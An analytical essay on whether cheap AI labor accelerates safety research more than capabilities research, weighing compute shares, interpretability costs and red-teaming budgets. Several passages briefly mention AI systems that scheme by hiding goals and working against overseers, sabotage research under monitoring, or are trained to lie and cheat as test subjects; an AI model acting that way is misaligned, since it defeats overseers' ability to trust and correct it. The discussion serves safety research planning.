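# Does Cheap AI Labor Speed Up Safety Research More Than Capabilities Research? The Role of Compute

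## The two inputs to AI research: labor and compute

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) depends mainly on the labor of researchers and the computing power they use to test their ideas. AI systems now do a growing share of that labor. If AI labor becomes cheap while chips stay scarce, will research that makes AI systems safe speed up more than research that makes them more capable?

If AI labor speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, safeguards may arrive too late for the systems that need them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities could advance faster than the safeguards they require. They add that it is unclear whether AI tools raise the productivity of safety teams more or less than that of other teams.

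OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models grows faster than capacity. But the supply of compute is still growing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. AI labor can grow a good deal faster. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its announcement of a family of models, that its own use of AI agents, measured by the fragments of text they process, rose about 22-fold in six months. That growth started from a small base, and the amount of text processed is a poor measure of work done. Still, these figures make it reasonable to ask what happens when AI labor grows rapidly and the supply of chips barely changes.

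### Research labor

Research labor means the thinking, coding and analysis that go into research, whoever does them. The part that AI systems do is AI labor.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how AI and human labor combine inside one company. By mid-August 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence) ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday put in by people in the research organization. This figure is self-reported and measures running time, not finished work. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. So AI labor in 2026 was plentiful for code and troubleshooting but scarce for judgment, whereas the opening question is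 about AI labor that can do most of the job.

### Three uses of compute

Researchers call computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations or in dollars of chip time. An AI company uses compute in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Experiment compute is used for research experiments, such as training two small models to compare two methods, running a set of tests on a model, or trying out a large training run at a smaller scale. It does not include the final training run, which produces the version of a model that the company releases. Inference compute is used to run models after training, whether they are answering customers or doing research.

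Final training runs take up a smaller share of R&D compute spending than outsiders tend to think. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6 percent of that $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they find 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, artificial training data, and models that were never released. These numbers are rough, and the OpenAI figures rest partly on projections that the company showed to investors. The percentages are also shares of spending, not of computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computation is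 probably higher.

Final training runs affect what a company can sell. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute for these runs could hold back capabilities even while research advances quickly. But the pace of research itself depends mainly on labor and experiments.

AI labor complicates the division between labor and compute because it runs on chips too. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at one percent or less to grow that much, and Cunningham and colleagues think this spending is probably still low compared with spending on salaries and experiments. How much AI labor costs to run and which work it crowds out are budget questions that need separate treatment.

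Safety researchers constantly have to run finished models to learn how they behave. This looks like inference, but it makes more sense to classify the chip time by the model's role. It is a labor cost when the model is doing the research and experiment compute when the model is being studied. Before releasing GPT‑5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of roughly 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, on automated attacks meant to expose the model's weak points. That is about 80 years on a single chip. Some of that time went to running the model under attack, which is experiment compute, and some presumably went to running the attackers, which is labor, so the total still has to be divided between the two.

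### One week of a project

OpenAI uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze, and communicate. A hypothetical project illustrates which input each phase uses. In it, three researchers suspect that a certain kind of text in a chatbot's training data makes it flatter its users.

On Monday they read earlier results, debate whether the idea is worth a week of work, and settle on a test. They will train twenty small models, ten on the full data and ten on the data with the suspect text removed, and compare how often each group flatters users. Monday's work is all research labor, and people do nearly all of it.

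On Tuesday, coding agents write the questions that measure flattery and the filter that removes the text. The researchers review and correct the code. This is research labor again, but AI now does much of it, and the chip time the agents use counts as inference compute.

The team launches the twenty training runs on Wednesday morning. The chip time these runs use is experiment compute. Two runs crash and an agent restarts them, but otherwise the team mostly waits.

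On Thursday the results look odd. An agent draws the charts, a researcher examines them, and by noon they find a bug that let half of the suspect text through the filter. Ten of the models are useless, so the team fixes the filter and retrains them overnight.

On Friday they find a small effect. They write it up and ask for more chips, because nobody knows yet whether the effect holds in a bigger model. None of this work has involved a final training run. If the result holds up, the filter may be used to train a released model some months later.

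If this team had unlimited AI labor, the work it did on Monday and Tuesday might take an hour. A careful agent would catch the bug before launch and save ten training runs, so in this case labor would replace compute. But the remaining runs would take as long as before, and if the team came up with fifty such projects a week, most of their runs would have to wait for the same chips.

OpenAI expects something like this on a larger scale. In its view, compute already limits progress and may limit it more as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. Experiments per person rose along with the use of coding agents, but the company's stock of compute also grew a lot over the period, so we can't tell from these figures how much the extra labor achieved on its own.

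### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do the same with fewer resources. Examples include designing new network architectures, finding better training data, and rewriting the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic so that they run faster on a given chip.

Safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through error, through misuse, or by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. Chan and colleagues count both safety and capabilities research as AI research and development. Their examples of safety research include interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its failures first). They also propose experiments to measure how often a company's monitoring catches an AI system that has been told to sabotage research.

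Some work is both safety and capabilities research. Training a model to follow its user's instructions makes it a better product and, in many situations, safer. The flattery project could belong to either field, depending on whether the team worries that flattery misleads users or that it annoys them. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. If so, building one contributes to both fields, even though it looks like capabilities research.

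A project's purpose usually shows whether it is safety or capabilities research, but not always. This unclear boundary complicates any estimate of how much compute each field needs. When a capabilities team pays for a large training run and a safety team then studies the resulting model, the cost appears only in the capabilities budget, although both fields use the model.

### Complements and substitutes

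Cheap AI labor helps research more if it can replace compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes when one can replace the other, and complements when more of one is of little use without more of the other.

Whether two inputs are complements or substitutes can depend on the job. Suppose a group of friends is moving house with one van. If the new flat is across town, a second friend makes the loading much quicker and a third helps a bit, but a tenth can only wait for the van to come back. The friends and the van are complements. If the new flat is across the street, the friends can carry the boxes by hand, and enough of them can manage without the van, so the two are substitutes.

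Labor can substitute for compute more easily in some research tasks than in others. A researcher with spare time can save compute by checking code before a large run, working out which three of twenty planned experiments are worth doing, or getting more out of existing results. It is much harder to predict by reasoning alone how a large model would behave if nobody has trained it.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a possible bottleneck. If capable AI systems and experiment compute are strong complements, further gains in the AI systems add less and less to research while compute stays fixed. Their model covers only progress in capabilities. Safety research might reach this bottleneck at a different point, or not at all, because the two fields may contain different mixes of tasks.

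### Speedup and safety advantage

A field's speedup is its rate of progress with AI labor added, divided by its rate before. If safety researchers now learn in three months what used to take them a year, their speedup is 4.

The safety advantage is the speedup of safety research divided by the speedup of capabilities research. If AI labor makes safety research six times as fast and capabilities research three times as fast, the safety advantage is 2. Safety research then makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace in the time capabilities research makes one year's worth. A value of 1 means that AI labor speeds up both fields equally, and a value below 1 means that it speeds up capabilities research more.

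The measure compares each field with its own past, so it doesn't require a common unit for progress in, say, interpretability and chip efficiency. It does require estimating how fast each field moves, and Chan and colleagues note that this is harder for safety. The measure also doesn't show whether safety research is adequate, since safety research that starts far behind can have a safety advantage of 2 and still come too late.

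### Two illustrative teams

A hypothetical safety team spends 20% of its budget on experiment compute and 80% on research labor, while a hypothetical capabilities team spends 60% on experiment compute and 40% on labor. Labor includes both salaries and the cost of the chips that run AI researchers.

A team's compute share is the fraction of each research dollar that it spends on experiments, which is 0.2 for the safety team and 0.6 for the capabilities team. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report a broader number, the percentage of total research and development spending that goes to compute of any kind, including the compute that runs AI workers. If a team replaced all its staff with AI systems, this percentage would rise to nearly 100, but the team's compute share could stay the same.

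A team's spending on an input indicates how much that input matters to its research. If one more dollar of chips would bring the capabilities team more progress than one more dollar of labor, a sensible manager moves money into chips until the last dollar spent on each brings the same progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that at that point, if doubling every input doubles the research effort, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in research effort from one percent more of that input. One percent more experiment compute gives the capabilities team 0.6 percent more research effort and the safety team 0.2 percent more. Real managers misjudge these returns, so their budgets reflect what they believe about the inputs, which is still informative.

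These weights hold for small changes around the present budget. Estimating the effect of a large increase in AI labor also requires knowing how easily labor can replace compute. A later formula combines this substitutability with the compute share.

The 0.2 and the 0.6 are assumptions that will be tested later against what is known about real research. Company accounts don't provide these figures directly. For example, Epoch AI divides the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but doesn't separate safety from capabilities.

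## The case that AI labor will speed safety research more

In many plans for building very capable AI safely, a company builds an AI system that is about as good at research as a person, sets it to work on alignment research, and uses the results to make the next, stronger system safe. (Alignment research is the part of safety research aimed at making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) In April 2025 Michael Dickens, who argues for slowing AI development, asked in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* whether companies would do this. They already employ many human researchers, and only a small percentage of them work on alignment. Dickens expects companies to use AI workers the same way, in which case capabilities would probably outpace safety.

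The argument that AI labor favors safety appears in two replies to Dickens. Josh You wrote that everyone agrees capabilities research takes a lot of compute, but he could not think of any safety experiments close to the scale of training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time). So even if a company put most of its resources into capabilities, a big increase in safety labor could still help safety more. He also said he did not feel well informed about how much compute matters for safety.

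Another commenter wrote that safety research currently seems more short of labor than capabilities research. The commenter thought researchers could in principle solve a large fraction of safety through theoretical work that uses no compute, which seems harder to do for capabilities. In an imagined dialogue in the same comment, Bob worries that AI labor will speed up AI progress so much that nobody will have time to solve alignment. Alice answers that the same labor could speed up alignment by a similar amount or more, because of "compute bottlenecks hitting capabilities harder".

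We can quantify Alice's answer using the two illustrative teams from the previous section. One percent more labor gives the safety team, with its compute share of 0.2, about 0.8 percent more research effort. It gives the capabilities team, with a share of 0.6, about 0.4 percent more. The same percentage increase in labor therefore helps the safety team twice as much, at least for small increases. But these shares are assumptions. The commenters offer no measurements to support them, but they give three separate reasons to believe them, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

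### Theory needs almost no compute

Proofs and conceptual arguments take thinking time and little else, so a team that did only theory would have a compute share close to zero. With ten times as much labor, it would produce roughly ten times as much research, provided the extra workers didn't duplicate each other's work, no matter how few chips the company could spare for experiments.

This favors safety only if theoretical work can solve a large part of the safety problem and can't do as much for capabilities. The second condition looks plausible, because a new training method is of little use until somebody has trained a model with it and found that it works better than the old one.

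The condition on safety is more doubtful. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's alignment work, told Daniel Filan that aligning systems vastly smarter than people might require formal verification or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees. He didn't know what would be feasible, even with a lot of cognitive labor. He wanted the first automated researchers to work out how to align the next version of themselves, which could then take on harder problems. He didn't expect them to start with formal verification or theoretical guarantees.

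The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view in the fifth essay of his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He uses "conceptual" for research that neither experiments nor formal proofs can check, and notes that such work has the advantage that it doesn't have to wait for experiments. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the top human experts without a major conceptual advance of this kind. He thinks they mainly need much more of the experimental work they already do. If Carlsmith is right, cheap labor for conceptual research would help most after automated alignment researchers exist, and less with building them. He also considers conceptual work the hardest kind to evaluate, which would limit how much extra labor could achieve.

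### Useful experiments can be small

Most of the safety research that Carlsmith has in mind involves experiments, so the compute argument depends heavily on how much compute those experiments need. Researchers can limit it by training small models from scratch, like the flattery team in the previous section, or by taking a large model that somebody else has already trained and examining it or training it a little further.

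OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes how the company further trained models derived from GPT‑3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. This took less than two percent of the compute used for GPT‑3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People preferred InstructGPT to an original model 100 times larger, so a fairly small amount of compute made a large difference to how the model behaved. However, work on following instructions belongs to both safety and capabilities research, and the two percent covers only applying the method. All the experiments that led to it may have used much more compute.

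Carlsmith described another advantage of alignment research in a talk at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, 2025). Alignment researchers can repeat experiments quickly, and they can read and change anything inside the model they study. He points out that biologists and neuroscientists have nothing like this access to what they study. When experiments are quick and cheap, a team with more labor can test more of its ideas.

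Cheap experiments on small or existing models help only if their results hold for the systems that people are worried about. Carlsmith describes a case in which such experiments would not be enough. Ordinary pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, might produce models that scheme, meaning they hide their goals and work against the people overseeing them. Researchers might then have to try many different kinds of pretraining, and the experiments could "get compute-intensive fast".

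The argument also requires capabilities experiments to be harder to shrink than safety experiments. The size of each field's largest run is weak evidence of this, because a thousand small runs can use as many chips as one big one. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which suggests that much of the cost of capabilities research lies elsewhere. So even if Josh You is right that no safety experiment comes near frontier scale, the two fields could still spend similar fractions of their budgets on experiments. Safety teams may also run small experiments because nobody gives them the chips for large ones.

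### Safety research is short of people

Leike argued that safety lacks people in March 2022, before the exchange under Dickens's post. His short essay *Alignment MVP* (short for "minimum viable product") proposes building an AI system just good and trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research. He wrote that talent was the main constraint on alignment research because there were many more promising projects than people to pursue them. He argued that automation would let organizations turn compute, and therefore money, into alignment progress.

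Leike means inference compute here, and he doesn't estimate how much more compute the AI researchers would need for experiments. In its August 2022 post, OpenAI likewise aims to hand over almost all the cognitive labor of alignment research to AI systems. The only compute number in the post is the InstructGPT figure.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then using "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its efforts. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, but did not specify the split between running the AI researchers and running their experiments. Leike told Filan that AI workers scale much better than human ones because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips that run AI models.

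Leike also told Filan that he wanted to automate 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks in alignment research, because this would produce 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much output. If human labor is the only limit, people who have to do just one task in a hundred can complete about a hundred times as many projects. But Leike's estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the extra projects' experiments.

Leike says in the interview that the community working to make AI more capable is already large, so if automation benefits both communities equally, alignment gains more because its community is smaller. None of these writings argues that safety research needs less experiment compute than capabilities research.

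Whether AI labor helps the smaller field more depends on how companies allocate it. Suppose 50 people work on safety and 1,000 on capabilities. If each field receives 1,000 AI researchers as capable as the human ones, the safety workforce grows 21-fold and the capabilities workforce only doubles. If each field instead receives 20 AI researchers for every person it has, both grow 21-fold and the smaller field gains no advantage. A company that now spends a few percent of its budget on safety seems more likely to allocate AI labor roughly in proportion to its existing staff.

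Cheap AI labor could still speed up safety research more if safety has fewer people relative to chips than capabilities does, and if AI can do the missing work. Leike divides alignment research into ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing code for experiments, running them and looking at the results, and deciding what to study in a field he calls vague and confusing. He expects general progress in AI to automate the engineering, but says that to speed up alignment in particular, researchers have to find out how to automate the decisions.

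But Leike had conceded in *Alignment MVP* that empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on much the same work as other machine-learning researchers. By the time AI systems contribute much to alignment, they may already be automating capabilities research. This makes compute more important to the argument. If AI labor can do both fields' work equally well, safety will gain more from it mainly because safety research is less limited by the compute needed for experiments.

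Safety research may also lack institutional capacity more than it lacks people or chips. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper, disputes that alignment research will speed up as AI systems become more capable. It argues that progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity, which more capable AI doesn't supply by itself.

Carlsmith also bases his case for automation on labor. He argues that capabilities research could soon have huge amounts of fast AI labor, and that if safety research still depended on slow and scarce humans, they would not have enough time. This is a reason to automate safety research, but it doesn't imply that safety research would speed up more than capabilities research once both fields had AI labor. In both the essay and the talk, he lists too little investment in compute among the ways automated alignment research could fail.

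### How a fixed safety budget could be enough

If AI labor does favor safety, Dickens's worry about budgets is somewhat less serious. The commenter who wrote the dialogue asked readers to imagine a company that spends 5 percent of its resources on alignment now and still spends 5 percent when it has human-level AI. That share might be enough, because the labor it buys gets better as alignment gets harder.

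Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop each new generation of models, but its safety team needs 18 months to learn how to make a generation safe, so the team falls further behind every year. AI labor then makes capabilities research three times as fast and safety research six times as fast. A new generation now takes 4 months and the safety work takes 3, so the safety team can keep up with the same share of the budget. But if making each generation safe also became twice as hard, the safety work would take 6 months and the team would fall behind again.

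The commenter accepts this limit. Whether the plan works depends on how hard alignment is relative to capabilities, and its chance of success probably keeps rising as more resources go into alignment. The plan would also benefit if alignment has a scalable solution, meaning one that keeps working as systems become more capable, which it might. Alignment research would then be more or less finished, while capabilities research would still be looking for better algorithms.

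Without such a solution, the safety team has to succeed again with every generation of AI systems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the hope that each generation will work with human researchers on how to align the next, and that this work will remain feasible if the gap in capability between generations stays small. The first generation must not be scheming, or its research could not be trusted.

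When a company's total compute grows, safety research gets more compute even if its share stays constant. In the scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a company's total compute doubles every six months, so a 5 percent share for safety provides twice as much compute after six months and eight times as much after 18 months. But in this scenario the probability of a catastrophe is 75 percent if the company keeps its original split of 5 percent for safety, 50 percent for capabilities research and 45 percent for customers.

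That 75 percent is a risk judgment built into the scenario, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. In Gan's model, safety learning also depends on the share of compute rather than the amount, so adding chips doesn't speed it up. We therefore can't use the scenario to judge whether 5 percent would be enough in reality, but it illustrates that a safety budget can grow eightfold and still leave a large risk.

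Jan Wehner describes a possible success scenario that he calls World 2. By 2030, AI systems can contribute to many areas of AI research. Safety research makes massive progress that year, and researchers solve key problems in alignment theory and interpretability. Capabilities research depends mostly on huge increases in compute, so the additional labor hardly speeds it up. By the time AI can greatly accelerate capabilities research, in 2032, the key safety problems have already been solved.

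In World 1 the order is reversed. AI labor makes capabilities research ten times as fast by 2030, and a single year brings advances comparable to those of 2015 to 2025. Alignment research speeds up greatly only in 2032, because it depends on new conceptual insights and has fewer clear signs of success to guide it. It makes some progress but lags far behind. Wehner himself rates safety research as less limited by compute, but he forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will speed up first for other reasons.

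World 2 is an extreme case, because AI labor does almost nothing for capabilities research for two years. If safety research ran at ten times its old speed during that time, it would make 20 years of progress while capabilities research made two. The argument can succeed in much less extreme cases, as the example of the 12-month generations shows, but only if compute holds capabilities research back to some degree.

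### The premises

In its fullest form, including the claim that a fixed budget could be enough, the argument rests on seven premises:

1. AI systems can do most of the labor of safety research, including the choice of what to study, about as well and as early as they can do the labor of capabilities research.
2. A shortage of labor is what mainly slows safety research today.
3. Capabilities research needs a lot of experiment compute, and extra labor can replace only a limited part of it.
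4. Safety research has a lower compute share than capabilities research, and this remains true as the systems it studies become more capable.
5. Theory, small models and existing models can answer most of the important safety questions, and capabilities teams can't get by equally well with cheap experiments.
6. Companies give safety teams at least a constant share of AI labor and experiment compute as the totals grow.
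7. Each new generation of AI systems doesn't become harder to make safe faster than safety research speeds up relative to capabilities research.

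## The case that safety research needs much compute too

Safety teams run mostly small experiments, but this may only be because they have few chips and choose projects to fit. A team given a hundred times as many chips might find good uses for all of them. In that case, safety research's low share of compute would reflect company budgets more than the needs of the research.

Some safety projects use little compute because more would add little to the work, while others do so because their teams don't have enough chips. Teams in the second group would run larger experiments, and learn more from them, if they had more chips.

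Rationing would change the figures for the two illustrative teams, because the share of a budget spent on chips reflects how much they matter only if the team can move money freely between chips and labor. Suppose the safety team spends 20 percent of its budget on experiments because its company caps its chips, and one percent more compute would actually increase its research effort by 0.4 percent. One percent more labor would then increase its effort by 0.6 percent instead of 0.8. The same increase in labor would still give the capabilities team 0.4 percent more effort, so labor would help safety one and a half times as much instead of twice as much. If the true weight of compute in safety research were 0.6, the advantage would disappear. But companies also limit the chips of capabilities teams, so the capabilities team's budget share could understate the importance of compute too.

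### The cost of finding every feature

Josh You suggested in the 2025 exchange that safety experiments stay far below frontier scale, but he gave a counter-example in the same comment. He quoted *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which examines the inner workings of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The researchers had found millions of meaningful patterns, called features, inside the model, but thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They wrote that finding all the features in all layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". Josh You added that there are probably many other expensive experiments worth running if safety teams had cheap compute.

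As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A single activation usually responds to many unrelated things, and researchers can't learn much from it, so interpretability researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the list into a much longer one in which only a few entries are nonzero, then rebuilds the original list from those entries. Because the autoencoder can use only a few entries at a time, many of them come to represent one recognizable thing each. These entries are called features, and one of those found in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

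The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, and both tend to be greater for larger models. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. On GPT‑4, the text needed to finish training an autoencoder grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65, so ten times as many features needed about 4.5 times as much text and about 45 times as much compute.

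Both projects covered only a small part of their models. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders at a single layer, halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest had 34 million features, about 65 percent of which never became active in a test on ten million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Gao and colleagues also studied one layer, training an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT‑4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT‑4's compute, so the autoencoder had evidently missed a lot of the information in the activations.

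Google DeepMind covered every layer, but in much smaller models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders on the Gemma 2 models, mostly on the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). This took over 20 percent of the compute used to train GPT‑3. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the same total at about 15 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

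These figures allow a rough check of Anthropic's claim. Gemma Scope trained about five versions of each autoencoder with different settings, so a single complete set took something like 3 percent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. If researchers wanted ten times as many features in each layer, and the trend from GPT‑4 held, they would need 45 times as much compute, or about 1.3 times what training the model took. For a hundred times as many features, they would need about 60 times the training compute. This estimate applies a trend from GPT‑4 to a different model and a different kind of autoencoder, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of several. But if Gemma Scope found only a small fraction of the features, finding the rest could well take more compute than training the model did.

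Researchers may never need all of a model's features; a team that wants to catch a model lying might need only a few hundred. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that it is unclear whether today's methods of studying a model's internal mechanisms are suitable and sufficient for the failures that matter most. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, say they are less excited than before about new autoencoder designs and more interested in using autoencoders to debug strange behavior in real models.

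Better methods also reduce the compute needed. Anthropic's 34-million-feature autoencoder ended up with about 12 million features in use. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-feature autoencoder in a way that left only 7 percent of its features unused, which gave them about 15 million working features from an autoencoder half the size. The comparison is loose because they studied a different model, but it is a good example of labor replacing compute. For autoencoders that span many layers, McDougall and colleagues used specialized code to make computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of with its square.

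After finding the features, researchers also want to know which ones act on which others to produce a behavior, a chain they call a circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the compute needed for this search grows with the number of candidate links. One family of methods needs a separate adjustable number for every possible link, so having ten times as many features requires a hundred times as many numbers. Some researchers avoid autoencoders and trace circuits through the model's own neurons, which requires no extra training.

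### Compute used by individual projects

Interpretability is only one kind of safety research, and other kinds use far less or far more compute. Safety papers often don't report their total compute, so the table below combines published figures with estimates. The figures are in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Training a model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at 40 percent of its top speed. Training GPT‑3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

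The rows marked "example" describe invented projects of plausible size, because no published total was available to convert.

| Kind of work | Project | FLOP | H100 hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A proof or conceptual argument | almost none | almost none | Leaves out chips that run AI labor |
| Interpretability on a small model | One autoencoder with 32,768 features on GPT‑2 small, 4 billion tokens | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | Estimate, example |
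| Tests through an API | 10,000 questions of 2,000 tokens each, to a model that uses 100 billion parameters | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | Estimate, example |
| Data filtering, small | 30 training runs, 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens each | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 25 | Estimate, example |
| Model trained to show a flaw | Further training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 30 | Estimate, example |
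| Training to follow instructions | InstructGPT | under 6 × 10²¹ | under 4,500 | Published share of GPT‑3's training, converted |
| Interpretability of whole models | Gemma Scope 2 | 5 × 10²² or more | 35,000 or more | Estimate from its parameter count |
| Interpretability of whole models | Gemma Scope | over 6 × 10²² | over 45,000 | Published share of GPT‑3's training, converted |
| Data filtering, larger | 30 training runs, 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens each | 2 × 10²³ | 125,000 | Estimate, example |
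| Automated attacks before a release | OpenAI's tests of GPT‑5.6 | 3 × 10²³ | 220,000 | Published A100 hours, converted |
| Near-complete interpretability | Ten times Gemma Scope's features in Gemma 2 9B | 6 × 10²³ | 400,000 | Estimate from the trend above |

The Gemma Scope 2 figure is the least certain of those for real projects. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the team trained over a trillion parameters in total and stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first suite. The estimate assumes that each autoencoder was trained on 8 billion tokens, which was typical for the first suite. It leaves out failed runs and the compute used to collect activations from the Gemma models. The same method gives too low a figure for the original Gemma Scope, so the true figure for Gemma Scope 2 is probably higher than estimated.

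An API is the interface outsiders use to send text to a company's model. A "model trained to show a flaw" is one that researchers deliberately train to lie, flatter or cheat, to test whether their methods would detect the flaw. The two data-filtering rows use the first section's flattery project, which took 30 training runs in all.

The most compute-intensive project in the table uses about 300,000 times as much compute as the small autoencoder. A safety team's compute share must therefore depend heavily on which of these projects it does, and an average across them would mean little.

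A project can use a lot of compute and still have a low compute share. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the chips for Gemma Scope cost roughly $90,000. The paper has ten authors. If they did two years of work in total, at $300,000 a year, labor cost $600,000 and the project's compute share was about 0.13. With one year of work, it was about 0.23. The salaries and working time are guesses, and the estimate ignores the cost of storing some 20 petabytes of data. But a project that its own paper describes as expensive could easily have a compute share near the 0.2 assumed for the illustrative safety team.

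In the flattery project, three people working for a week cost about $18,000 at the same salary. The small version of their experiment needs $50 worth of chips, so its compute share is close to zero. In the larger version, each model has 70 times as many parameters and reads 70 times as many tokens, so the chips cost 4,900 times as much, or about $250,000. If the work still took one week, the compute share would be 0.93, far above the 0.6 assumed for the capabilities team. The larger runs would take more time and care, which would lower the share, but it would still be above 0.6.

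### Dickens's reply

When another commenter suggested that theory could solve much of alignment without any compute, Michael Dickens replied that AI companies don't seem to believe this, or at least Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic has claimed that it needs to build frontier systems to do safety research on them. If that is right, alignment experiments will need more and more compute as models grow, and automated alignment research won't have a significant advantage over automated capabilities research.

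Dickens said this was not a straightforward contradiction. He suspects theory is underrated, and he found the commenter's view more reasonable than Anthropic's. His reply is aimed at companies that want safety research to depend on frontier models yet stay cheap as those models become more expensive.

A company could answer that safety researchers need a frontier model to exist but don't have to pay to train it. The company trains the model once, mainly to sell it, and any number of safety teams can then study it, usually for far less than the cost of training.

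Most of the table supports this answer. InstructGPT needed less than 2 percent of the compute used to train GPT‑3. Gemma Scope took about 15 percent of its model's training compute, which is a lot, but that compute produced five versions of every autoencoder and a set that other researchers can reuse for free. Gao and colleagues' experiments on how autoencoders scale on GPT‑4 took roughly between a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of its pretraining compute. OpenAI's attacks on GPT‑5.6 used about as much compute as training GPT‑3, but training a frontier model in 2026 takes far more.

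Some of this work even takes less compute relative to training as models grow. When developers make a model ten times larger, they normally train it on more text. If the text also grows tenfold, training takes a hundred times as much compute. Running a test of 10,000 questions takes only ten times as much, because the number of questions stays the same.

Safety researchers can't rely on someone else's finished model when they are studying training itself. To find out whether filtering the training data makes a model more honest, for example, a team has to train one model with the filter and one without. Carlsmith worries that this kind of research on pretraining could quickly become compute-intensive.

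The same applies to models that developers build to be understandable from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their connections set to zero. The circuits for simple tasks in these models are about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well, which makes them much easier to understand. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that convert activations between the two. This could help people understand a model that already exists, but it still requires training a sparse one.

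The answer is also weak for near-complete interpretability, where the estimate above exceeds the compute used for training, and for the search for rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of a million. Testers need about three million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At 2,000 tokens each, with the model from the table, that takes around 900 H100 hours. If the failure appears only in long tasks in which an agent processes a million tokens, the search takes around 430,000 H100 hours. Clever testers can do much better than random sampling, and automated attacks are meant to help them, but OpenAI's use of 700,000 A100 hours suggests that the search still takes a lot of compute.

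So Dickens is right about some kinds of safety research and probably wrong about most of what safety teams do now. Companies that expect low-compute safety research to keep up with capabilities research need to know whether they can do without the kinds that use a lot of compute.

### Which work is cheap by nature

Theory is the clearest case of safety research that inherently needs little compute, because it requires almost no experiments. Simple methods for reading and steering a model need nearly as little. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers they add to the activations to push the model toward some behavior. Lieberum and colleagues contrast both methods with autoencoders, which they call highly expensive to train. A team with a hundred times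 as many chips could build more probes, but each probe would hardly improve.

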